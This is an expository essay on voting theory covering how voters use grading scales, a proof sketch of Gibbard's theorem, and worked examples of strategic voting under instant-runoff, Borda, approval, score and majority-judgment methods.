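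Different standards may even help a large group. Suppose everyone agrees that A deserves 80 out of 100 and B deserves 70. If all voters approve of anyone above 60, A and B tie. If the voters' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 80 percent approve of A and 70 percent of B, so A correctly ranks above B. Morreau's *Supergrading* develops a grading method that uses such differences to distinguish between more items. Morreau and Lyon's *How common standards can diminish collective intelligence* (2016) studies the effect of different standards in a computer simulation of groups of physicians.

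Elections are a harder case than medical judgments because physicians are trying to discover the same facts, while voters also disagree about what they want. Differences in voters' grading standards may not cancel out either. If A's supporters tend to grade strictly and B's generously, B's supporters give A fairly good marks while A's supporters give B poor ones. A gains from the difference, and a larger electorate won't correct it.

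### How voters use the scale

People do read the same verbal label differently. Morreau cites studies in which graduate students and members of a scientific advisory board interpreted terms like "likely" and "almost certain" very differently. *The wisdom of collective grading* mentions similar concerns about the labels organizations use to assess risk. These labels describe probabilities, so the studies are only indirect evidence of how voters read words like "good" and "poor" on a ballot.

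Experiments at French elections provide more direct evidence. In April 2007, Balinski and Laraki invited voters at three polling stations in Orsay, near Paris, to grade the 12 presidential candidates on a six-grade scale. On the 1,733 valid ballots, voters gave the top grade to an average of 0.69 candidates, so at least 31 percent of them gave it to nobody. If everyone had rescaled, every ballot would have included a top grade. Many voters therefore seem to have judged the candidates by a standard that none of them met. But the ballots didn't count toward the election, so voters had little to gain by using the whole scale.

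During the 2012 French presidential election, Antoinette Baujard and colleagues asked voters to rate the candidates on several numerical scales. One used the marks 0, 1 and 2, and another used −1, 0 and 1. The two are mathematically equivalent, since adding 1 to every mark on the second gives the first, but participants didn't treat them that way. Negative marks had a symbolic force that affected some candidates more than others. Hillinger's proposed scale of −1, 0 and 1 might therefore produce a different winner from a scale of 0, 1 and 2, even with the same voters and candidates.

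The Orsay ballots are evidence against complete rescaling, but we can't tell from them how the same voters would have graded a shorter list of candidates. Partial rescaling could still matter in a close race, as it does when C withdraws in the example above. In a better test, people would grade a list of candidates, then grade the rest again after a losing candidate is removed.

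## What Gibbard's theorem says and how it is proved

Rated ballots escape Arrow's theorem only if voters' marks mean more than a ranking does. Gibbard's theorem applies whatever the marks mean, because it concerns only the actions available to each voter and the outcome that each combination of actions produces.

### Game forms, dominant strategies and dictators

A game form is a game without the players' preferences. The rules of chess, for example, determine which moves lead to which result, but not which result a player wants. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, sets out the formal definition. There are n players and a set X of possible outcomes. Each player i has a set Sᵢ of strategies, which are the actions open to her. The game form is a function g that assigns an outcome g(s₁, ..., sₙ) to every combination of strategies, one for each player. Gibbard's theorem also uses these terms:

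- A strategy is dominant for a player with certain preferences if, whatever the others do, it gives her an outcome at least as good as any other strategy would.
- A game form is straightforward, or strategy-proof, if every player has a dominant strategy for every ranking of the outcomes she might hold.
- A player is a dictator if, for every possible outcome x, she has a strategy that produces x whatever the others do.

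The theorem states that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

A dictator in Gibbard's sense must be able to force a result, which Arrow's definition doesn't require. Zelig, the committee member who copies his neighbor's opinions, is a dictator by Arrow's definition but not by Gibbard's, because one vote on a committee of three can't force a result.

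With only two possible outcomes, a procedure can be straightforward without having a dictator. Under majority vote, a voter can never do better than to vote for the option she prefers. The same is true if a proposal needs two thirds of the votes to pass.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a procedure can have a dictator even when another voter's best ballot depends on how others vote. Suppose voter 1 may either name the winner or abstain, and if she abstains, the others hold a Borda election. Voter 1 is a dictator, but the others may still need to predict each other's ballots in case she abstains.

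### Why every kind of ballot fits

The definition of a game form doesn't restrict what a strategy can be. With three candidates, a voter who has to rank them without ties has 6 strategies. An approval voter has 8, and a voter who scores each candidate from 0 to 10 in whole numbers has 1,331. All three voting methods are game forms, because each has a counting rule that turns the voters' choices into a winner.

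If an election has several rounds, a strategy is a complete plan for all of them. Suppose three candidates stand and the top two go on to a runoff. A plan then consists of a first-round vote and a choice for each of the three possible runoffs, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 plans. If the authorities publish the first-round totals, a voter's plan can also depend on those, which gives her many more plans. The theorem also applies if a computer program discards ballots it classifies as insincere, because the program, however complicated, is part of the rule that turns ballots into an outcome.

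The theorem's main restriction is that chance must play no role, even in breaking ties. It also assumes that players might rank the outcomes in any order.

### An approval election with no best ballot

Suppose three voters use approval voting to choose between A, B and C, and the counters break ties alphabetically. One voter prefers A to B and B to C. The table shows who wins for each of her eight possible ballots, given two different sets of totals from the other voters.

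| She approves of | Winner if the others' totals are A 1, B 2, C 2 | Winner if the others' totals are A 0, B 1, C 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | B | C |
| A | A | C |
| B | B | B |
| C | C | C |
| A and B | B | B |
| A and C | C | C |
| B and C | B | C |
| A, B and C | B | C |

With the totals in the middle column, A, her favorite, wins only if she approves of A alone. With the totals in the last column, A can't win, and C wins unless she approves of B, with or without A. No ballot is best in both cases, so she has no dominant strategy.

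The problem doesn't depend on the alphabetical tiebreak, which just keeps the example simple. Suppose many people vote, ties are settled by lot, and before her ballot is counted A and B are tied, with C far behind. If she approves of A alone, A wins, but if she also approves of B, the tie remains. Now suppose instead that B and C are tied, with A far behind. If she approves of B but not C, B wins, but if she approves of A alone, B and C remain tied.

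A longer scale doesn't help. Suppose the voters score the candidates from 0 to 10, and the totals in the table are ten times as large. If the others' totals for A, B and C are 10, 20 and 20, she can elect A only by giving A a 10 and the others 0. If they are 0, 10 and 20, she can stop C only by giving B a 10 and C a 0. She can't know whether to give B a 0 or a 10 without knowing how the others voted.

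The same thing happens under median grading. Suppose the other two voters give A a 0 and a 6, B a 0 and a 10, and C two 0s. A's median can't exceed 6, and B's median is whatever grade our voter gives B, so A can win only if she gives B at most 6. If the others instead give A two 0s, B a 0 and a 10, and C two 7s, C wins unless our voter gives B at least 7.

The approval voter can honestly approve of A alone or of both A and B, since each ballot is consistent with her preferences. As Vlek explains, a game form doesn't specify which strategy is honest for a player with given preferences, so we can't call it manipulable until someone adds that information. Gibbard therefore stated his general theorem in terms of dominant strategies rather than honesty.

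### Why strategy-proof rules override large majorities

The majority cycle shows why strategy-proofness is hard to achieve. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and a strategy-proof ranked rule elects A. Voter 2 ranks A last, so she prefers any other result. If moving C to the top of her ballot changed the result, the rule would not be strategy-proof. A must therefore still win, even though two of the three voters now rank C first.

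The same reasoning works if the rule elects B or C, because the winner is always some voter's last choice, and that voter can give another candidate a two-thirds majority of first places without changing the result. In *Parallel proofs of Arrow's and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, Quesada (2005) proves more generally that, with at least three voters and three candidates, no strategy-proof rule always elects a candidate whom a majority ranks first. He also shows that Arrow's independence condition conflicts with the same principle applied to collective rankings, which requires the majority's first choice to be ranked first.

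This alone rules out most methods anyone would propose. Gibbard's proof also shows that a single voter must be able to determine the outcome.

### From dominant strategies to a rule on rankings

Gibbard's strategy is to turn any straightforward game form into a social welfare function and then apply Arrow's theorem. Let g be a straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes. For each player i and each ranking Rᵢ she might hold, pick one of her dominant strategies and call it σᵢ(Rᵢ). If the players hold the rankings R₁ to Rₙ and all use these strategies, the outcome is

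v(R₁, ..., Rₙ) = g(σ₁(R₁), ..., σₙ(Rₙ)).

The function v works as if each voter told an assistant her ranking and the assistant cast her dominant ballot for her. The ballot may consist of scores or approvals, but v takes only rankings as input. A voter can't gain by reporting a false ranking, because that could only change which ballot the assistant casts, and no ballot ever serves her better than her dominant one. So v is strategy-proof.

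The proof relies on the fact that v picks a member of a set Z whenever every voter ranks all the members of Z above all other outcomes. To see why, take any combination of ballots that produces an outcome in Z under g, and let the voters replace these ballots, one at a time, with their dominant ones. Switching to her dominant ballot cannot make a voter worse off. Since she prefers everything in Z to everything outside it, the outcome stays in Z after each switch.

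### Building a collective ranking

Next, Gibbard uses v to build a collective ranking of the outcomes by comparing each pair. Let Q be a fixed ranking without ties, such as alphabetical order. To compare x and y, he moves both to the top of every voter's ranking, keeping them in the voter's order, or in the order of Q if the voter is indifferent between them. He arranges all other outcomes below them in the order of Q and applies v to these altered rankings. By the fact above, the result is either x or y, and he ranks that outcome above the other.

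The result has to meet Arrow's conditions. It covers every profile, because v does. It satisfies weak Pareto, because if every voter prefers x to y, x is at the top of every altered ranking and v picks it. It satisfies independence, because the altered rankings keep only how each voter orders x and y.

The collective order must also be transitive. Since each comparison has a strict winner, it's enough to show that there are no cycles of three. Suppose x comes out above y, y above z, and z above x. We move all three to the top of every voter's ranking, again keeping her order and using Q as before. The outcome under v is then one of the three, and we can assume it is x because the cycle is symmetric.

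Now let the voters, one at a time, move y from the top three to its place in Q's order below x and z. If one of these changes replaced x with a new winner w, there would be two possibilities:

- The voter's new ranking places w above x. Then w must be z, because only z can be above x there. Her old ranking also placed z above x, so someone whose true ranking was the old one would gain by submitting the new one.
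- The voter's new ranking places w below x. Then someone whose true ranking was the new one would gain by submitting the old one.

Neither is possible, because v is strategy-proof. So x still wins when every ranking has only x and z at the top. This is how we compare x with z, so x comes out above z, which contradicts the assumption that z comes out above x.

The collective order is therefore a ranking, and the construction gives a social welfare function that meets all of Arrow's conditions except perhaps non-dictatorship. By Arrow's theorem, this function has a dictator, d, so it ranks x above y whenever d strictly prefers x to y.

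### Why Arrow's dictator controls the original procedure

So far, d is a dictator only for the social welfare function that Gibbard constructed. He still has to show that d can force any outcome in the original game form g, where the other players may choose any strategy, even one that makes no sense given their preferences.

Suppose d plays her dominant strategy for some ranking that puts x alone at the top, but the others' strategies produce a different outcome, y. Suppose also that each of the others ranks y first, x second, and the rest in Q's order. If they switch, one at a time, to their dominant strategies for this ranking, the outcome stays y, because each of them already has her favorite and a dominant strategy can't give her anything worse.

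Next, d changes her submitted ranking to x first, y second, and the rest in Q's order. If the outcome became x, she would have gained, since her original ranking also put x first. If it became anything other than x or y, someone who truly held the new ranking would gain by going back to the old one. The outcome therefore remains y.

All the voters now have x and y at the top of their rankings and the rest in Q's order, and v picks y. By construction, the collective ranking then puts y above x. But d prefers x to y, and since she is Arrow's dictator, the collective ranking must put x above y. This contradiction shows that her strategy forces x. The same argument works for every other outcome, so d is a dictator of g.

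### The theorem for ranked ballots

A ranked voting rule is a game form in which the strategies are rankings, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows quickly from Gibbard's theorem. Suppose at least three candidates can win and an honest ranking is always a dominant strategy. By Gibbard's theorem, some voter can secure the election of whichever of these candidates she chooses. Her honest ballot must give her a result at least as good as the ballot that elects her favorite does, so it elects her favorite too.

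Asking only for a winner does not avoid Arrow's difficulty if the voting rule must also be strategy-proof. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, introduces the result by noting that we often don't need to rank all the alternatives.

Gibbard's theorem depends on how many candidates can win, not how many are on the ballot. If five candidates stand but the rule holds a majority vote between A and B and ignores the rest, it is strategy-proof and has no dictator, but supporters of the other three have no way to elect their candidate.

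Gibbard illustrated manipulation with a Borda election in which each ballot gives four alternatives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of rank. One voter ranks them x, y, z, w, and two voters rank them w, x, y, z. Honest ballots give x 10 points and w 9, so x wins. If one of the two voters who prefer w moves x to the bottom of her ballot, x falls to 8 points and w wins with 9.

Gibbard's general theorem implies that under ranked methods, an honest ballot is sometimes not a voter's best choice, and that voters cannot rely on some dishonest ballot in every situation either. For instance, under a rule that reads every ballot upside down, voters might always do best to submit their rankings in reverse. But if at least three candidates can win, such a rule also has a dictator.

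### The conjecture and the two proofs

The philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson conjectured the result in a 1961 article. They wrote that "it seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" under which nobody could ever gain by voting insincerely. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, remarks that the conjecture, which later became one of the field's most famous theorems, appeared in the article only in passing.

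Dummett did not try to prove it at the time because he assumed it would be "frightfully difficult to prove", as he explained in a 2004 conversation that Fara and Salles recorded in *An Interview with Michael Dummett*. While preparing his book *Voting Procedures* (1984), he learned from a history of the subject by Amartya Sen that Gibbard and Satterthwaite had proved it. He worked out his own proof before looking at Gibbard's, and was annoyed to find that he could have done so at any time. He thought it essential to include the theorem because some advocates of the single transferable vote, a ranked method that can fill several seats, had claimed that voters could gain nothing by voting strategically under it.

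Satterthwaite reached the theorem independently in his 1973 doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin. Northwestern University issued his discussion paper *The Existence of a Strategy Proof Voting Procedure* (Satterthwaite, 1973) the same year. He wrote his better-known 1975 article after reading Gibbard's proof, according to *Mark Allen Satterthwaite* (Eichinger, 2009).

Satterthwaite's own proof doesn't use Arrow's theorem. It starts with one voter and three candidates and adds voters one at a time. A rule for n + 1 voters can be split into six rules for n voters, one for each ranking without ties that the additional voter might submit. The larger rule is strategy-proof only if all six smaller rules are, and if the additional voter can never gain by misreporting her ranking to select a different one of the six. Satterthwaite sorted the possible combinations of six rules into classes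 and discarded those that the additional voter could manipulate. Eichinger reports that 17 classes remained. Every rule in them either has a dictator or leaves at least one of the three candidates unable to win. A further induction extends the result to more candidates.

### How strategy-proofness relates to Arrow's conditions

Vlek reports that the economist William Vickrey had already argued in 1960 that any rule satisfying Arrow's conditions of independence and positive association (monotonicity) is immune to manipulation. Vickrey also conjectured the converse, and Gibbard's proof supports that conjecture.

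Vickrey's own direction is easy to prove if there are no ties. Suppose a social welfare function has both properties, and the candidate at the top of its ranking is elected. Suppose also that x wins when a voter is honest, y wins when she submits a false ballot, and she prefers y to x. The collective order of x and y has changed, so by independence her reported order must have changed too, which means her false ballot places x above y. If she corrects it by moving y back above x, y rises on her ballot but falls below x in the collective ranking, which violates monotonicity.

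Together with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this gives another proof of Arrow's theorem for his 1950 conditions, again without ties. Since the rule is strategy-proof, the top candidate is always the same voter's favorite. If she prefers x to y, she could move x to the top of her ballot, and x would come first. By independence, x is above y even if she doesn't.

In his 1975 article, Satterthwaite showed that strategy-proof procedures correspond one to one with social welfare functions that meet independence, monotonicity and a condition like non-imposition. Eichinger notes that Satterthwaite saw this as a new justification for Arrow's conditions. People who find independence arbitrary may still want a procedure that gives nobody a reason to vote dishonestly, and finding one is equivalent to finding a function that meets those conditions.

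This partly supports Iain McLean's view that giving up independence leads to manipulation. Independence prevents manipulation only in combination with the other conditions, and with three or more candidates, no method without a dictator satisfies them all. The correspondence doesn't show that methods that violate independence less often are harder to manipulate.

*A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) uses the known result that a rule under which every candidate can win is strategy-proof exactly when it is unanimous and monotonic. A unanimous rule elects any candidate whom everyone ranks first. Monotonicity here is a stronger condition than Arrow's. It requires that a winner still win after ballots change, provided no candidate moves from below her to above her on any ballot.

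Plurality fails this test in the election with 21 voters, where A leads B by 8 votes to 7. C's supporters already rank A last, so moving B to first place on their ballots doesn't move any candidate past A. Yet if two of them do it, B beats A by 9 votes to 8. If ties are broken alphabetically, A still wins after the first voter switches, and B wins after the second. The second voter therefore gains by misreporting her preferences, and the theorem requires only one such voter.

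Quesada connects the two theorems through a simpler kind of rule, in which each voter names one candidate. Suppose the winner is always someone whom at least one voter named, and stays the winner as long as all the voters who named her continue to do so. With at least two voters and three candidates, one voter must then decide every election alone. Quesada shows that Arrow's conditions make the top of the collective ranking behave like such a rule, and that strategy-proofness does the same for the winner of an election, though it is a different requirement from Arrow's conditions.

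### Why rated methods escape only Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is not about strategy, even though Gibbard uses it in his proof. Endriss (2017) points out in *Strategic Manipulation* that we have to distinguish a voter's ballot from her actual preferences only when we study strategy-proofness.

Gibbard's theorem covers rated methods even though its proof uses Arrow's theorem, which is about rankings. The rankings in the proof are the voters' preferences, and their ballots can take any form. If score voting were strategy-proof, a voter could choose her scores from her ranking of the outcomes alone, without considering the strength of her preferences, because whether a strategy is dominant depends only on that ranking. The method would then work like a ranked one, and Arrow's theorem would apply to it.

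Score voting does not work like that, as the examples show, and so it has no dominant strategies. It meets the restated independence condition and responds positively to higher scores, but these properties don't prevent strategic voting as Vickrey's conditions do for a ranked rule. Vickrey's argument requires that a voter can affect the collective order of two candidates only by reversing their order on her ballot. With scores, she can keep A above B and still help A by lowering B from 8 to 0. The restated condition allows such a change to affect the result, which is also why score voting can respond to strength of preference.

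Smith, an advocate of score voting, considers Gibbard's theorem more profound than Arrow's but presents it as a result about rankings without ties. He says approval and score voting have a "narrow escape hatch" because voters can give two candidates the same mark. He argues that a voter who knows the others' totals can always find a best ballot that never places a candidate above one she prefers. He grants, however, that neither method is fully strategy-proof.

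This is an advantage, but Gibbard's theorem still applies. In the approval example, the voter has such a ballot in both situations, but it is a different ballot in each, so she needs to know which situation she is in.

Smith also criticizes Gibbard for assuming that voters know all the other votes, but the definition of a dominant strategy doesn't require this. A voter with a dominant strategy could use it without knowing anything about the other votes, and the theorem shows that no acceptable procedure gives every voter a dominant strategy. Smith is right, however, that real voters usually know something about the other votes, perhaps from a poll, and the theorem doesn't show how they should use that information.

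## What strategic voting looks like on ranked and on rated ballots

Gibbard's theorem implies that no ballot is always best, but not that voters must misstate the order of their preferences. The distinction matters little on a ranked ballot, because a voter who has to rank every candidate without ties has only one honest ballot. If another ballot serves her better, it places some candidate above one she prefers. On a rated ballot, she can express the same order with many different sets of scores and choose the set that helps her most.

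### Reversing an order on a ranked ballot

Take again the 100 voters with these preferences:

| | 40 voters | 35 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | B |
| Second | B | B | A |
| Third | C | A | C |

Under instant-runoff voting, B is eliminated first and A beats C by 65 to 35. C's supporters like A least. If six of them rank B first, B has 31 first preferences and C has 29, so C is eliminated instead and B beats A by 60 to 40. To get their second choice instead of their last, the six had to rank B above their favorite, C, which reformers call favorite betrayal.

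Under the Borda count, a common tactic is burying, in which voters rank a strong rival lower than they honestly would. Honest ballots give B 125 points, A 105 and C 70. A's 40 supporters can't give A any more points, but they can take some from B. If 21 of them rank C above B, B falls to 104 and A wins. The tactic can also backfire, because every such ballot gives C a point. If 36 of them do it, C wins with 106 points, although all 40 like C least. *Electoral reform* (Laraki, 2022) reports that Pierre Daunou tried Borda's method in the French Academy of Sciences and rejected it because voters could manipulate it.

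Burying also works under Condorcet methods. B is the Condorcet winner here, but if 26 of A's supporters rank C above B, C beats B by 61 to 39 and the majorities form a cycle. A then wins under minimax because its only defeat, by 60 to 40, is the narrowest of the three.

Some ranked methods let voters leave candidates off the ballot, which can let a voter gain without reversing any preferences. Suppose a Borda count gives no points to unranked candidates. If 21 of A's supporters rank only A, B again drops to 104 points and A wins. C gains nothing, so the tactic remains safe even if all 40 of A's supporters use it.

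### Exaggerating on a rated ballot

In the score election with three voters, voters 1 and 2 score A at 10, B at 8 and C at 0, while voter 3 scores A at 4, B at 10 and C at 0. Suppose the voters now adjust their scores in turn:

| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Honest scores | 24 | 26 |
| Voter 1 lowers B from 8 to 5 | 24 | 23 |
| Voter 3 lowers A from 4 to 0 | 20 | 23 |
| Voters 1 and 2 lower B to 0 | 20 | 10 |

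The voters who make each change prefer the new winner to the old one, and no voter scores a candidate above one she likes better. By the end, every score is a 10 or a 0, and the election has become a majority vote between A and B. The scores no longer show that voters 1 and 2 like B almost as much as they like A.

Voters who exaggerate their scores have more influence than those who don't. A voter who scores A at 10 and B at 8 moves the contest between them by 2 points, while one who scores them 10 and 0 moves it by 10. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* makes this a main objection to approval and score voting, saying that strategic voters will always have a significant advantage over less informed ones. Strategic voters don't always have an advantage, since withholding support from a second choice can help elect a last choice. Informed voters also have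 an advantage under instant-runoff voting, as the example of C's six supporters shows.

A voter who knows everyone else's scores never needs to score a candidate she likes less above one she likes more. Let W be the best candidate she can get elected with any ballot. She gives the top score to W and to everyone she likes better, and the bottom score to the rest. No other ballot gives W more points or the candidates below W fewer, so none of those candidates can beat W. She therefore gets W elected using only the top and bottom scores.

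### Why strategic scores go to the ends of the scale

Real voters don't know the totals, but extreme scores are still usually best. Let u(x) be the value a voter places on x winning, and p(x, y) the chance that one more point would decide a close race between x and y. In a large election where three-way ties are negligible, each point she gives x is worth about

g(x) = the sum, over every other candidate y, of p(x, y) × (u(x) − u(y)).

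This value is nearly the same for the first point as for the tenth, so she should give x all 10 points if it is positive and none if it is negative. Suppose she values A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0. Then g(B) = 8p(B, C) − 2p(A, B), so she should give B a 10 if a close race between B and C is more than a quarter as likely as one between A and B, and a 0 otherwise. A strategic score voter therefore gives each candidate either a 10 or a 0, as on an approval ballot, and which candidates get a 10 depends on the polls.

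For her favorite, g can't be negative, because u(x) − u(y) is never negative. Giving a favorite the top score is also safe in small elections and doesn't require estimating probabilities. Under approval and score voting, raising A's score doesn't change the other totals, so the winner either stays the same or becomes A. But on an instant-runoff ballot, ranking C first can cause B to be eliminated.

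Smith (2000) argues in *Range voting* that a plurality voter should desert a minor candidate for the better of the two frontrunners, even if she thinks the minor candidate is a million times better, because a vote for a hopeless candidate has almost no chance of affecting the result. Under score voting, she can give both the top score. Smith models votes as independent tosses of a biased coin. With a million voters and a bias of 51 to 49, the chance that one vote decides a two-candidate race is about 10⁻⁹⁰. But if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, he finds that the chance is about one in a million. Since polls leave some doubt about the bias, his case for deserting a favorite is weaker than the first figure suggests, though the incentive remains.

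### What Brams and Fishburn proved about approval ballots

The best-known defense of approval voting against the charge of strategic voting comes from Brams and Fishburn's *Approval Voting* (1978). They assume that voters cast only admissible ballots, which are those that no other ballot dominates. One ballot dominates another if it is at least as good for the voter however everyone else votes, and sometimes better. Under approval voting, a ballot is admissible exactly when it includes all of the voter's favorites and none of the candidates she likes least. A ballot is sincere if, for each candidate it includes, it also includes everyone the voter prefers to that candidate.

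Their results depend on how many levels of preference a voter has:

- With two levels, such as candidates she likes and candidates she doesn't, a voter has only one admissible approval ballot, and it is sincere. She never has to think about the other votes.
- With three levels, all her admissible ballots are sincere, but she has more than one. If she ranks three candidates A, B, C, she can approve of A alone or of A and B.
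- With four or more levels, some admissible ballots are insincere.

In some voting systems, voters choose a set of candidates without ranking or scoring them, and the systems differ in how many candidates a voter may choose. Among these, only approval voting gives every voter with two levels of preference a single admissible ballot, and only approval voting guarantees sincerity for every voter with three. These theorems are therefore a reason to prefer approval voting to plurality, but they don't cover instant-runoff or score voting.

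Under approval voting, an insincere ballot can be the best choice for a voter with four levels of preference. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to D. Every other voter approves either both A and B or both C and D, so the candidates in each pair are tied with each other. She expects one pair to lead by at least two votes but doesn't know which. Her best ballot approves A and C, because it elects the candidate she prefers from whichever pair leads. This ballot is insincere because it approves C but not B, whom she prefers to C.

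| She approves of | Result if A and B lead | Result if C and D lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | A wins | C and D tie |
| A and B | A and B tie | C and D tie |
| A, B and C | A and B tie | C wins |
| A and C | A wins | C wins |

Approving of A and C is best in both cases, even though it skips B, whom she prefers to C. The gap helps only because she does not know which pair is ahead. If she did, a sincere ballot would do just as well. For the same reason, a score voter in her position might give the four candidates 10, 0, 10 and 0, which places C above B. So exaggerating without reversing a preference is always enough with three candidates, but not always with four. Such cases seem to matter little in practice, since Lehtinen's *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* describes approval ballots with gaps as extremely rare.

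Brams and Fishburn think many voters have only two or three levels of preference when there are few candidates. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, calls the two-level assumption contrived and empirically unlikely, and notes that the strongest results all depend on it.

### The standoff between two allied camps

Voters with three levels have to decide whether to approve of their second choice, and allied camps can make that decision hard for each other. Brams and Fishburn discuss the 1970 election for the US Senate in New York, which the conservative James Buckley won under plurality with 39 percent of the vote. The more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, had 37 and 24 percent. Suppose that Buckley's supporters had approved only of Buckley, and that everyone else had liked Buckley least. Under approval voting, the result would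 have depended on what the two liberal camps did:

| | Goodell's supporters approve of both | Goodell's supporters approve only of Goodell |
|---|---|---|
| Ottinger's supporters approve of both | Ottinger and Goodell tie at 61 | Goodell wins, 61 to 39 for Buckley |
| Ottinger's supporters approve only of Ottinger | Ottinger wins, 61 to 39 for Buckley | Buckley wins, 39 to 37 for Ottinger |

Each camp does best if it approves only its own candidate while the other camp approves both. If both camps approve only their own, Buckley wins again. In 2007, the political scientist Jack Nagel named this problem the Burr dilemma, after Aaron Burr, who tied with Thomas Jefferson for president in 1800 when each elector cast two votes. Smith and Smith quote his explanation that two candidates who seek support from the same voters want those voters to approve of them both, but each also has a reason to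 want a few approvals that the other doesn't get.

The standoff has to be nearly complete for Buckley to win, since he loses if slightly more than one in twelve of Goodell's supporters also approve of Ottinger. Brams and Fishburn cite an estimate that Goodell would have won under approval voting with about 59 percent, against about 55 percent for each of the other two, partly because some of Buckley's voters would also have approved of him. Under score voting, a voter can give the allied candidate a 5. If everyone in both camps did so, Ottinger would beat Buckley by the equivalent of 49 full marks to 39. Approval voting gives the same totals if half of each camp approves of both allied candidates.

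Ranked ballots don't prevent trouble between allies either. *Phenomenon like "Burr Dilemma" for IRV (instant runoff voting)* gives an example with 59 voters, of whom 20 rank the candidates Hamilton, Jefferson, Burr; 10 rank them Jefferson, Hamilton, Burr; and 29 rank them Burr, Jefferson, Hamilton. Jefferson is eliminated first, and Hamilton beats Burr by 30 to 29. Ten of Burr's supporters could elect Jefferson, their second choice, by ranking him first instead of Burr. In New York, Ottinger's supporters would only have had to add a second name.

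### Whether a rated ballot has an honest form

Critics reply that the lack of reversals is a poor measure of honesty. Niemi argues that having several sincere ballots to choose from "almost begs voters to behave strategically". A plurality voter who likes C best can vote honestly for C without studying the polls, but an approval voter who wants to be honest still has to decide how far down her ranking to approve candidates, and more than one cutoff is honest.

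Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, give an example with 15 voters. Six rank the candidates A, C, B, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. If everyone approves only of their favorite, A wins with 6 votes to 5 for B and 4 for C. If two of C's supporters also approve of B, B wins with 7. If instead three of B's supporters also approve of C, C wins with 7. All these ballots are sincere, and the voters who approve of a second candidate get a result they prefer to A. Saari and Van Newenhizen prove that any system with several ways to count the same ranking, including score voting, has elections in which sincere voters can produce every possible order of the candidates. They write that a voter "need not misrepresent his beliefs" to manipulate such a system.

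Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) answered in *The responsiveness of approval voting* that this indeterminacy is a virtue, because voters with the same ranking may feel differently about their second choice, and approval voting lets the result reflect those feelings. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) replied in *Is approval voting an ‘unmitigated evil’?* that small changes in voters' decisions can change the outcome, so small groups can manipulate it.

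The theorem alone doesn't settle this dispute. It shows that voters' rankings don't determine the result of an approval election, which is a fault only if the result should depend on rankings alone. The critics' case is stronger when voters use polls to decide which candidates to approve, because the result then reflects their guesses about how others will vote as well as their opinions of the candidates.

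Whether voter 1 was dishonest when she lowered B's score from 8 to 5 depends on what the scores mean. If a score describes how good she thinks B is, the 5 is false. If it is only an amount of support, the 5 isn't false, but then the original totals of 26 and 24 were no evidence that B would satisfy the voters more. An advocate of score voting can't claim both that scores measure strength of preference and that changing them for advantage is honest. Dasgupta and Maskin take the fact that cardinal methods can't be strategy-proof as support for Arrow's doubts about measuring strength of preference.

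Avoiding reversals still has some value. When a voter with three candidates exaggerates as voter 1 did, readers of her ballot can trust that she prefers the candidate with the higher score, whereas six of C's supporters in the instant-runoff election cast ballots that contradicted their true preferences. But an extreme ballot omits much of the voter's order because it gives several candidates the same mark. And an observer who knew everyone's true ranking could identify the six strategic voters, but could not distinguish the approval voters who added a name from those who honestly approved of two candidates.

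### Whether medians resist exaggeration

Balinski and Laraki say majority judgment reduces these problems because it uses medians. Suppose five voters score a candidate at 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The average is 6.4 and the median is 6. If the voter who gave the 9 changes it to a 10, the average rises to 6.6, but the median stays at 6. The voter who gave the 4 can't lower the median by changing it to a 0 either.

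Suppose a voter wants a candidate's final grade to be as close as possible to the grade she thinks right. If the rule always takes the grade at a fixed place in the ordered list of the candidate's grades, such as the median or the second highest, she can't do better than to give the grade she thinks right. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, proved that these are the only grading rules with this property.

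In an election, however, voters usually care more about who wins. Balinski and Laraki proved that no grading rule is strategy-proof for voters with that aim, but medians give partial protection. If B finishes above A, a voter who graded A above B can't both raise A's median and lower B's. If she can raise A's median, her grade for A is no higher than that median. Her grade for B is lower still, so it is already below B's median and lowering it has no effect. Some voters can do neither. In the score example, A wins on medians by 10 to 8, and voter 3, who gave A a 4 and B a 10, can't lower A's median or raise B's.

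Other voters still have useful opportunities. In an earlier example, three voters graded two candidates like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Excellent | Good |
| Voter 2 | Poor | Terrible |
| Voter 3 | Terrible | Acceptable |

B wins because B's median is acceptable and A's is poor. If voter 1 lowers B from good to terrible, B's median becomes terrible and A wins. Voter 2 can also make A win by raising A from poor to excellent.

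Balinski and Laraki measure manipulability by adding the number of voters who can raise a candidate's final grade to the number who can lower it. With five voters, the sum is at most 6 if the final grade is the median, but it can be 10 if the final grade is the average, because every voter may be able to both raise and lower it. They also show that under the median, a randomly chosen voter never has much more than a one-half chance of being able to push a grade in the direction she wants. These figures don't measure how often moving a grade changes the winner.

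The abstract of their book *Majority judgment* says the method "elicits honesty", but these theorems support that claim only for voters who care about the grades themselves. A voter who cares only whether A or B wins loses nothing by grading her preferred candidate excellent and the other terrible. If everyone does this, the majority's candidate gets a median grade of excellent and the other gets terrible, so majority judgment becomes a majority vote, as score voting did.

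Experts also disagree about which methods are easiest to manipulate. Laraki names the methods that add up points, and Brams names the Borda count. But Saari, in *Susceptibility to manipulation*, finds that with three candidates, Borda is the least open to manipulation by small groups. Saari and Van Newenhizen remark that one can justify any system as strategically the best by choosing suitable assumptions.

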